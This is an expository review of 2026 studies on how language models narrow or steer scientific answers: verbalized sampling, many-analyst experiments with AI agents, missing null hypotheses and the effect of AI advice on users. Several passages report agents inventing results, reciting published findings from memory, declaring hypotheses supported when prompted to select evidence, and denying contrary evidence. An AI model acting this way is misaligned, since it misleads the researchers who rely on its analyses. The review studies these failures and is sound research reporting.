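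Rewording a request can produce more varied text without clearly producing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five new ways, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The answers became much more varied by the embedding measures, and the most common idea appeared less often. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 at best, an increase that could have been due to chance. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, the number of different fruits rose from 4 to 12, but durian alone made up 44% of the answers.

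Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers at once, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues recommend a prompt that requests five responses sampled from the full range of possibilities. They reason that a request for one joke returns the model's most likely joke, while a list with probabilities can reproduce the spread the model learned from text. In creative writing, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On poems by one open model, it kept about 67% of the variety the model had before post-training, compared with 24% for an ordinary request. Much of the variety missing from ordinary responses was therefore still available after post-training.

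Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it gave 93% of the correct ones with the plain request and 78% with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 89%.

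For a scientific dispute, though, readers need to know how likely each answer is, as well as what the answers are. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with how often answers appeared in training text. In one test, a model's probabilities for the 50 American states closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web pages. That is a good result if the goal is to imitate text, but the ulcer literature shows that such counts can be a poor guide to the evidence.

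### Rewarding a set of answers

Developers could instead change what they reward. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation, which gives a bonus to good answers that the original model rarely produced. In the 60/30/10 example with β = 0.05 and equal rewards, the formula gives all three answers the same probability if B gets a bonus of 0.05 × ln(60/30), or about 0.035, and C gets about 0.09. In tests on language models and on a model that designs molecules, the method increased variety without lowering quality.

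An equal split is useful to someone who wants many different molecules to try, but it is false balance for someone who wants to know the state of the evidence, because it gives an effective number of 3 when the evidence supports 2.45. *PRISM* (2026) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also train models to keep several good solutions available, but workable solutions to a coding problem, like molecules to try, don't need weights to show which is best supported.

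*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to what a scientific answer requires. It divides each reward by the answer's current probability, so rare answers receive a larger reward when they appear. Training then converges to a point where each answer's probability is proportional to its original reward. For example, rewards of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give probabilities of exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. But someone has to choose those rewards, which for an open question means judging how strongly the evidence supports each answer before training begins.

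## One dataset, many analysts: how conclusions vary when models do the analysis

Researchers can test how firmly a dataset supports an answer by having many analysts study it separately and comparing their conclusions. This was first tried with human teams. In 2026 several groups repeated it with AI agents, which can complete an entire analysis for a few dollars.

### Twenty-nine teams and a question about football

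*Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018) asked 29 teams of analysts whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Every team had the same data on 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of England, France, Germany and Spain, and on the referees those players had met during their careers.

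The estimates were odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means dark-skinned players had higher odds of a red card. They ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, meaning players with the darkest skin had 31% higher odds than those with the lightest. Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players had higher odds by a statistically significant margin, and the other nine found no significant effect.

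The teams made different but reasonable choices. For example, they adjusted the comparison for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, their expertise, nor peer ratings of their analyses readily explained the spread.

The extreme estimates make the disagreement look larger than it was. Of the 29 estimates, 24 were between 1.02 and 1.48, and the two highest were very imprecise. Seven of the nine teams without a significant result had estimates above 1. Most results therefore point to a small positive association, although the data could not show what caused it.

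Even so, a single team's result could have been badly misleading. One team's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.00 to 1.03, another's from 1.20 to 1.21 and a third's from 1.70 to 1.72. A reader who saw only one of these would have thought that the effect was known almost exactly. (None of the three teams allowed for the same players and referees appearing many times in the data, which tends to make intervals too narrow.)

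A confidence interval covers the uncertainty that comes from limited data, on the assumption that the method is right. The spread between teams shows how much the answer depends on the method. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, combine the two with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within an analysis + variance between analyses

If each analysis has a standard error of 0.10 and the results of different methods have a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined uncertainty is √(0.10² + 0.15²), or about 0.18. That is nearly twice the uncertainty reported for any one analysis.

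Few researchers can recruit 29 teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, Silberzahn and colleagues recommend an easier alternative called a multiverse analysis, in which one researcher runs every defensible analysis and reports all the results.

### Equally accurate models can give different results

A researcher who uses a language model also has to choose which model to use. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Pairs of models with similar scores gave different answers to 16 to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16 to 38%, and on GPQA it was 17 to 32%.

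The models would disagree even more if their mistakes were independent. If two models were each right 70% of the time and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about half the questions. Strong models therefore share many, but far from all, of their mistakes.

The remaining differences matter when researchers use a model to turn text into data. Yang and Wang simulated a drug study in which an annotator reads 10,000 patient records and marks those that mention a side effect. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on their scale. When the annotator mislabelled 15% of the records at random, the estimated effect was 0.62. Two other annotators were about 94% accurate but produced larger errors in the estimate because they missed side effects mainly in one group of patients. The estimate was 0.37 when that group was the patients on the new drug and 1.43 when it was the other patients.

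Results also varied by model in real studies. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American schoolchildren, human graders scored the pupils' essays, and their scores gave an effect size of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight models grade the essays instead. All eight produced a significant positive effect, with sizes ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. All were below the human figure, so comparing only the models would have understated how much the result depended on the grader.

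The second study, of Russian state television, found that the coverage linked Russian officials to good economic news more often than to bad. When eight models did the labelling, some reproduced this result, but two reversed it. Gemma-3-27B, which reversed it, and gpt-oss-120B, which reproduced it, labelled half of the news items differently. All eight were open models, and none was among the strongest available, so newer models might agree more closely.

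### When agents do the whole analysis

AI agents can also choose the statistical method, write the code and draw the conclusion. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran agents built on four models nearly 5,000 times on three datasets, including the football records. In pilot runs, some agents invented results or repeated the published football findings from memory. A second AI therefore audited every run, and 67% passed. Conclusions still varied widely among the runs that passed. They differed even on whether watching television news moves people's policy views closer to their stated ideology or further from it.

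Much of the variation in agents' answers can come from a single choice. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation. Both figures can be right because the fund's share price rose over the period, so readers need to know which measure the agent used.

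Agents built on the same model also tend to choose the same methods. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents built on Claude Sonnet used one statistic, while all the agents built on Claude Opus used another. A researcher who ran only Opus, even a hundred times, would have seen no sign that the first statistic was an option. Similarly, 34 of 35 agents built on OpenAI's Codex models counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents.

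Agents can be more or less varied than people, depending on what researchers count. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic type of regression. In an earlier study, 164 human teams examined similar questions, and 58% of them measured relative changes instead, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao concede that their instructions may have favoured regression.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found more variety. The study gave Codex and Claude Code survey data that 73 human teams had used to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did 20 runs. Codex tried about as many statistical models per run as a human team did, and Claude Code tried about three times as many. Their estimates were mostly close to the human ones, but both agents varied the choice of countries less than people did and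 rarely included Eastern Europe. The agents could search the web, where the human results were already available, so their estimates may not be fully independent of those results.

### Steering the conclusion

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, from a prompt that described the hypothesis as probably false to one that told the agent to maximise the evidence in favour and not to mention this in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme prompt and 23% of those with a neutral one, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

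Alizadeh and colleagues tried something similar with the immigration data. The table shows how many of 20 runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 3 |
| Agent told that it believes the hypothesis | 5 | 4 |
| Agent told to select supporting results | 18 | 5 |

Claude Code's conclusions changed while its estimates hardly did, so comparing only the estimates would have missed the change. Under the last prompt, it more often wrote plans without a rule for when the evidence would count as support, and in most of the runs without a rule, it then declared the hypothesis supported.

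In the study by Miao and colleagues, a stated belief had more influence. Human researchers who opposed immigration had tended to find that it reduces support for welfare, while those who favoured it tended to find the reverse. Agents with the same opposing views reproduced 72% of the gap between the two groups' estimates. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real relationship, the agents still reached opposing results, though the gap was smaller.

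Differences between the two studies probably explain much of this. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then choose one to report. Agents with opposite viewpoints got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked the final result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run and compared one viewpoint with none, not with its opposite. They also used newer AI models.

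Reviewers could not reliably detect the selection, because most of the chosen analyses were individually sound. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports in Miao and colleagues' study. For 31 of 40 sampled reports, at least two of three human experts found no major error.

Discussion between agents did not produce a better answer either. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of estimates. When the agents then read the five top-rated reports, their estimates converged sharply within the measures they adopted, apparently through imitation, though they had learned nothing new about the market. Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

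### Agents that keep their first idea

An agent may also stick to a conclusion after its own tests count against it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* gives an everyday example. ChatGPT predicted that a pen held at both ends would swing down if one hand let go. When a YouTuber then showed it live video of the pen staying level, it replied that the pen had rotated "exactly as expected".

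The main study behind the article is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026). It tested agents using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B on tasks in eight areas of science, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution by adding reagents and observing the result. Another copy of Claude labelled each step in the written records of 619 tasks, and its labels agreed with human ones about 96% of the time in a sample of 25.

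In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it, and in 53% it made a claim it never tested. In 71%, the agent never updated a belief. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%.

The percentages cover all the records, including any in which the first idea was right and needed no revision, so the last figure does not mean that agents ignored contrary evidence in the other 74%. Agents ignored results more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses (60%). The lower figure is more relevant to research, and it is still high.

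A model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the software around the model for only 1.5%. On tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when the researchers supplied nearly all the steps of a successful attempt. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may revise their ideas more readily.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes agents that had to record how strongly they believed each hypothesis and which evidence changed that belief. These records made their reasoning easier to follow, but the agents concluded that every hypothesis they had initially given a probability above 0.7 was supported. Their initial guesses may have been good, but if ten independent hypotheses each have an 80% chance of being right, all ten will hold up only about 11% of the time.

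### One run or the whole range

If an agent tends to keep its first idea, the result of a single run mostly reflects which idea came first. Agents also make selective reporting very cheap. In Miao and colleagues' study, a run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If one run in ten supports a hypothesis, as with Claude Code under the neutral prompt, a researcher who keeps trying until one does will need ten runs on average, at a total cost of about $17. The researcher could then report the favourable run without mentioning the other nine.

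The same low cost makes it practical to publish the whole range of results. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to collect 4,392 analyses of the immigration data, all of which had passed AI review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. So for this question, the choice of method created more uncertainty than the limited data did.

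Gao and Xiao applied the idea to ten published papers from a management journal. One agent listed the choices the original researchers could have made, a second removed the invalid ones, and others ran the remaining analyses and checked the code. This cost $28 to $96 per paper. The agents reproduced the original estimates in all ten papers. In six papers, more than 90% of the alternative analyses kept the direction of a main result. But the share that also kept it statistically significant ranged from 0 to 78%, partly because the agents often applied stricter tests than the original researchers had. Gao and Xiao warn against treating these results as verdicts, since researchers may disagree about which alternatives are reasonable.

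A range produced by AI can also be too narrow. Miao and colleagues found that 13.5% of the human analyses of immigration fell among the most extreme 5% of the agents' results, which they take as a sign of selective reporting by people. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model the agents never tried, so some of the human results may look extreme only because the agents' range was incomplete.

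To show readers the range of conclusions, a researcher would first have to publish the exact prompts, as Bertran and colleagues propose. A prompt that asks for supporting evidence can change the conclusion, and the report may not mention that request. The researcher should also state how many runs there were, which models produced them and how many runs failed an audit. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results differed even between runs with identical settings, and it recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers.

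Researchers should fix the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion before the runs begin, since Claude Code gave way at this step. They should also publish the full logs, because a checklist of expected choices is not enough. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that about a third of the 1,120 decisions Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their prepared list, and at least one of these changed a conclusion.

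Finally, the report should list the choices that change the answer, as well as how often each answer appeared. Of the 4,392 immigration analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate, but that share depends partly on how the agents chose to measure immigration. Analyses that used the number of immigrants already living in a country tended to give negative estimates, and those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones.

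## Hypotheses rated by thousands of scientists: variety and missing null hypotheses

The agents that analysed the immigration data all tested a hypothesis that people had chosen. Scientists now also ask language models to suggest hypotheses, and if the suggestions omit a plausible answer, scientists may never test it. In the largest study of such suggestions, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge ideas that models had derived from the researchers' own papers.

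An earlier version was titled *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. The current version, from December 2026, no longer says that AI fails to diverge. It reports that some models' hypotheses were about as varied as scientists' hypotheses, but that all the models rarely predicted no effect.

### Twenty-six models and 121,640 puzzles

Bao and colleagues collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review), all from after 2023 and most in biology and medicine. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted each paper's hypotheses and wrote a short background summary that ended with the puzzle the paper addressed, such as "How do androgen levels influence the development of gastric diseases?"

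Twenty-six models were then given the background and the puzzle, but not the authors' hypotheses. Each had to propose as many hypotheses as the authors did. Seven were reasoning models, including two "deep research" agents, and the other nineteen answered without writing out intermediate steps. All were released in 2025 or earlier.

To avoid revealing the authors' hypotheses, the researchers discarded any puzzle or background with a sentence too similar to one of those hypotheses. Two people then checked 300 of the remaining texts. One thought that 92% gave no clue to the direction of the hypotheses, and the other put the figure at 82%. Most of the doubtful cases were questions such as "How can we improve this treatment?", which imply that something will work.

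The researchers invited 112,101 authors to rate five of the AI hypotheses for their own paper. About 6% (6,749) took part, and 5,259 of them provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. They scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they were to pursue it. Participants resembled non-participants in age, publications, citations and previous work involving AI, but may have differed in their attitudes to AI.

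### Reasoning models were more varied

Bao and colleagues measured variety by subtracting each puzzle's numerical embedding from the hypothesis's embedding, which gave the distance and direction from the puzzle to the hypothesis. If a puzzle were at (2, 1) on a map and a hypothesis at (5, 3), the difference would be (3, 2). They reduced these differences to two or three dimensions and calculated how widely each model's differences were spread.

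When one common method reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, the average spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others. Two other reduction methods and a second embedding model gave the same ranking. The researchers found no significant difference between reasoning models and human authors. Non-reasoning models also gave especially similar answers to one another for the same paper, much as *Artificial Hivemind* found with creative requests.

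These results count against the general claim that language models narrow the range of hypotheses, because reasoning models did not show the narrowing that other models did. Reasoning models are also the kind that researchers are now most likely to use for difficult work.

But each model answered each puzzle only once, so the spread mainly reflects differences between its answers to thousands of different puzzles. A model could score well even if it gave the same idea to every researcher who asked about the same puzzle. The lack of a significant difference from humans is also weak evidence that the models' ideas are as varied as humans' ideas. Bao and colleagues ran further tests to rule out effects above a stated size for three other findings of no difference, but not for this one.

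### A study that found less variety

Tang and Yang (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea, which produced 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They then measured the average distance between the embeddings of ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers. The gap appeared in all 12 broad fields except mathematics. Four of the five models were fairly small open ones. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had the largest gap, at about 11%.

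Part of this gap may arise because the human papers in the comparison were the same ones the systems had started from. If three papers sit at 0, 5 and 10 on a line, ideas that draw on all three will tend to land near 5 and so look more concentrated than the papers. Tang and Yang also found that AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did. But the AI was given all five starting papers, while a later human paper counted if it cited just one of them.

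The comparison by Bao and colleagues is fairer in this respect because authors and models addressed the same puzzle. But Tang and Yang collected many ideas in each research area, so their study is better able to detect a system that keeps repeating the same few ideas.

Their study also tested systems that can revise their ideas, unlike the models in the larger study. Ideas from a single request had an average distance of 0.546. Co-Scientist, in which several agents propose, rank and rewrite competing hypotheses, reached 0.563, closing about a third of the gap with human papers. ResearchAgent, which plans in stages and checks each one, reached 0.570. However, Agent Laboratory, in which agents discuss proposals, scored slightly below the single request. The systems that revised could also search for more papers, which may explain some of their gains.

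More time does not always lead to wider exploration either. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that ran real experiments on two research questions. In trial runs, the agents often settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers didn't let them write their paper during the first 48 hours unless another agent judged they had explored enough. The agents still committed to unpromising approaches too early.

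### Predicting that nothing will happen

In statistics, every prediction of an effect has a null hypothesis as its formal opposite. If researchers predict that a drug will reduce deaths, the null hypothesis is that deaths will be the same with and without it. Bao and colleagues were interested in substantive null hypotheses, where the researcher actually expects no effect, difference or relationship. One of their examples is the prediction that bilingualism has no effect on certain mental skills after accounting for family income and education.

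Another example is the puzzle of how the mix of political views in people's social media feeds over about six months affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human hypothesis was that changing the mix would make no difference, because such feelings are rooted in stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would reduce hostility. OpenAI's o3 predicted that it would reduce hostility among weak partisans and increase it among strong ones. Neither model suggested that the mix might have no effect.

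Authors stated at least one substantive null hypothesis in about 0.8% of papers, and every model did so significantly less often. The table shows results for some of the models on a random sample of 10,000 papers, where the authors' rate was slightly higher than across all papers.

| Source | Reasoning model | Papers with a null hypothesis, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | – | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 33 |
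| Gemma 3 12B | no | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 5 |
| GPT-4o | no | 2 |
| o3 | yes | 2 |
| o3-mini | yes | 1 |

The reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses overall but were among the least likely to propose a null. A varied set of hypotheses can therefore still leave out one type of answer almost entirely.

When a paper's authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did so in 90.6% of cases. The models did show some sensitivity to the puzzle. When any model proposed a null, the authors had done so about 4% of the time, five times their usual rate. These figures imply that at least one of the 26 models proposed a null for about 2% of all papers. A researcher who consulted every model would therefore see a null more often than the authors proposed one, but would have to find it among 26 times as many hypotheses.

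The counts depend on a program that detects null hypotheses from their wording. In tests it made about 5 mistakes per 1,000 statements, which matters when the rate being measured is only 8 per 1,000. False alarms seem to be rare, since two people checked 100 statements from published abstracts that the program had flagged as null and confirmed them all. It is less clear how many null hypotheses the program misses. It was trained mostly on phrases such as "no effect", so it might miss a hypothesis that two things "vary independently".

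### Why a missing null matters, and how much

A null hypothesis is often a plausible answer to a question. For example, the gender similarities hypothesis holds that males and females do not differ on most psychological variables, contrary to a popular belief that they differ greatly. A review of 46 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones) supported it. Even a varied list of hypotheses about how men and women differ would have left it out.

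Researchers who expect no effect also design their studies differently. They need enough data to rule out any effect large enough to matter, and ruling out an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many participants.

In the sample of 10,000 papers, authors proposed null hypotheses about three times as often as Llama 3.1 8B and about a hundred times as often as o3-mini. But if all the hypotheses in 1,000 typical papers had come from a model, only about five to eight of those papers would have lost a null hypothesis. Most of the shortage comes from human authors, who proposed no null hypothesis in more than 99% of papers.

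Scientists report null results much more often than they predict them. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which about 32% of empirical psychology abstracts contained a negative statement. The measured rate of human null hypotheses could also be too high or too low. Some researchers may present an unexpected null result as a prediction, since they write their papers after seeing the results, while others may have predicted a null result and never published the study.

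### Why models avoid nulls

The researchers' main explanation is that journals favour positive findings, so failed experiments often go unpublished and models have less text about absent effects to learn from. Statements that are rare in the training text may become even rarer in a model's answers.

Post-training may also contribute. On a separate set of papers, the post-trained versions of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3B, proposed 71% and 91% fewer null hypotheses than the originals. But the post-trained version of a third, OLMo-3-7B, proposed 3% more. Bao and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern, but large falls in two of only three models are hard to dismiss.

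The instructions could also have discouraged null hypotheses. They asked for hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and a model that has learned that null results are hard to publish might avoid them. Giving some models more of each paper's introduction made no systematic difference, but the researchers did not report testing instructions that left out "publishable" or said that a null would be acceptable. Until someone tests this, the study shows only what models propose by default, which may differ from what they can propose.

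### Which ideas scientists would pursue

A wide range of suggestions helps little if researchers choose only the familiar ones. Authors in the survey were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own. They also cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than whether it was new. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.12 for novelty.

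This is sensible for an individual scientist with limited money and time. But a gastroenterologist who chose hypotheses this way in 1955 would probably have picked another hypothesis about acid. Some of the narrowing that critics attribute to AI could therefore happen when people choose among its suggestions, even if the suggestions are varied. The survey recorded only what authors said they would pursue, so it cannot show whether this happens in practice.

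AI hypotheses received their lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability in the social sciences. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where several theories compete and there is no consensus to reproduce. If so, models would be least useful for the questions with the widest range of plausible answers. But social scientists may be harsher judges, and the researchers say they cannot identify the cause.

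All the scientists knew they were rating ideas from AI, and no comparison group saw the same ideas with a human's name on them. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the ideas, although they did not rate them significantly lower for novelty, feasibility or probability. They may distrust AI or have enough ideas of their own. Knowing the source could have biased the ratings, but not the findings about variety and null hypotheses, because those come from the texts of the ideas.

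### AI systems as judges of ideas

A laboratory that generates thousands of hypotheses can't ask experts to read them all, so developers often use another language model to choose the best. Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales the scientists had used. The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was never above 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

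The models scored most hypotheses slightly above the middle of the scale, whereas authors often used the extremes. Telling the models to give very high and very low scores when appropriate hardly changed this. Because their scores were so similar, the models were also poor at choosing between two ideas. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored two hypotheses separately, it gave the higher score to the one the author found more novel only 30% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%, but the model often gave both the same score, which counted as a mistake. When asked directly which was more novel, it agreed with the author 53% of the time, and the best of the three models agreed 61% of the time. These choices also changed with the order of the hypotheses and the wording of the question.

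Human experts disagree too. For comparison, the researchers examined reviews of 26,731 conference submissions. When one reviewer preferred one paper to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. If reviewers' scores roughly follow a bell curve, the correlation ρ between them satisfies:

share of agreement = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

An agreement of 61% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, very close to the AI judges' upper limit of 0.35. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because reviewing a conference paper is a different task from rating a hypothesis about one's own work. Still, the AI judges' limit may reflect the subjectivity of these judgements as much as the weakness of the models.

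A consistent bias would be more worrying than random disagreement. In a separate test on 5,000 papers, two models rated the authors' hypotheses and the AI ones without knowing which were which. They gave the two groups similar scores for feasibility and probability but rated the AI hypotheses as clearly more novel. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.3 and the human ones 6.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.7 and 4.4. A laboratory that used a model with this bias to choose the most novel ideas would tend to discard the human ones.

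The AI ideas may really have been more novel, because the instructions asked for novelty. The authors did not rate their own hypotheses, so there is no expert judgement to compare with the models' preference.

Training on experts' ratings can produce a better judge, though it will also reproduce the experts' mistakes. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the authors' ratings, and its judgments then matched the authors' on 57 to 68% of pairs, depending on the field and the quality being judged.

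### Null statements in 39 million papers

The researchers also searched the abstracts of 38.9 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025 for sentences stating that an effect, difference or relationship was absent. Over that period, 74% of the medical abstracts and 77% of the social science abstracts had no such sentence. The share without one had been falling but rose sharply after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

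The timing fits the idea that AI is making null results rarer, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the change. The analysis compares whole fields before and after a date. It doesn't compare papers whose authors used AI with papers whose authors didn't. Other things also changed in those years; for example, the surge in Covid-19 research ended. Much of the work published in 2023 also began before ChatGPT existed, so AI could not have suggested its hypotheses.

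AI could have affected how authors wrote up that work. To test this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The rate of null statements did not change, so simple polishing is an unlikely cause. However, the abstracts came from arXiv, which mostly hosts computing, mathematics and physics, and a 2026 model may edit more carefully than the models authors used in 2023. The test also did not cover authors who ask a model to write an abstract from scratch, which requires the model to choose which findings to mention.

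An abstract leaves out much of what a paper reports, so a fall in null statements could mean that authors moved null results into the main text. The wording also cannot show whether a null statement was a prediction or a finding, and two people who tried to sort 100 of them this way often disagreed. The trend therefore cannot confirm that scientists are proposing fewer null hypotheses. In the same analysis, medical papers became less spread out in topic after 2022, a change that other researchers have studied in more detail.

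### A simulation of missing null results

Bao and colleagues end with a simulation of how a field might lose knowledge if AI increased the number of studies but made them more alike. The average squared error in the field's answer to a question is:

error = b² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Here b is the bias that all the studies share, σ² is the random variation in a single study's result, ρ is the share of that variation that the studies have in common, and n is the number of studies. More studies reduce only the last term. In the simulation, moving from no AI to full automation raises n from 3 to 30, but also raises ρ from 0.01 to 0.20 and adds a bias of 0.1. With σ = 1, the error under full automation is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.03, or about 0.24. The field's knowledge score, which is 1 minus the error, is therefore about 0.76.

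Hiding null results makes published effects look too large, which adds to the bias. The researchers assumed that a field without AI hides 75% of its null results and a fully automated one hides 85%. This assumption lowers the score under full automation from 0.76 to 0.56. The highest score comes from a mixture of human and AI work.

The paper presents the simulation as an illustration and does not estimate these settings from data. Small changes to them can alter the comparison. Under the paper's formulas, a field with no AI also scores about 0.56, so full automation makes almost no difference overall. If full automation left the share of hidden null results at 75%, the automated field would score about 0.61, higher than the field with no AI.

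## Experiments on users: AI advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A model that drops hedges or omits null hypotheses erodes scientific uncertainty only if people accept its answers. A physician who treats an AI answer as one colleague's guess can keep an open mind, even if the answer is worded confidently. Psychologists have begun to test how people respond to a confident AI answer to a question they would otherwise have left unanswered.

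### Six questions about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance for four experiments, and the fifth was a near-exact repeat of the first. All participants were given the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

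If AI advice is usually right, it is sensible to follow it, and a fall in "I don't know" answers doesn't indicate a problem. The researchers therefore asked about details that online texts rarely mention and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. For example, it said that Monica in *Like a Cat on a Highway* drives a Fiat 500, but her car is a Toyota Aygo.

The experiments randomly assigned participants to have access to the AI or not. In the first four experiments, people with access could ask for its advice on each question. In the last, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search engines. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined and the percentage they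 got right.

| Study | AI advice | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | on request | no | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | on request | no | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | on request | no | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | on request | yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | on request | no | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | on request | yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
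| 4 | displayed | no | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | displayed | yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI advice almost stopped declining to answer, whether or not they had asked for it. When no money was at stake, they were right about a third as often as people without AI (9.2% against 27.5%). They were also much more confident. In Study 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 38 without AI advice to 74 with it when money was at stake, and from 30 to 76 when it was not.

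People with AI advice declined fewer questions, and some evidently gave up an answer that would have been right. In the version of Study 3 without money, the share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 87%. About 30 points of that increase correspond to the fall in declined questions, and the other 17 to the fall in right answers.

The marking may have exaggerated this loss. For the question about Monica, the researchers accepted "a car" as correct, so a vague guess could earn a point that someone who copied "Fiat 500" would miss.

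### How far money restored caution

The payments made people somewhat more careful. In Study 3, which reminded people of the payments at every question, those with AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 without payments. They declined 8% of the questions instead of 2% and got 16% right instead of 11%. In Study 2, which explained the payments only once, people with AI also did better with payments, but they hardly declined more often.

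Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of money on how often people declined to answer, but they did not find this. In Study 3, payments raised the rate of declining by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it. People who had both AI advice and money at stake still declined far less often than people who had neither.

Under the payment rule, declining a question cost nothing, and answering paid on average only for someone who was more than 50% likely to be right. Study 3's percentages imply that people lost an average of 3 cents over the six questions without AI and 36 cents with it.

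### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

One interpretation from Marcoccia and colleagues is that people lower their threshold for answering once they have a fluent reply in front of them. The confidence ratings suggest a simpler explanation. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake were 74% sure on average. If that estimate had been accurate, answering would have earned them nearly 5 cents per question. So they may have kept the same threshold but become more confident because they believed the AI. The researchers accept that their data cannot separate trust in the AI from other explanations, such as people seeing less downside to committing to an answer.

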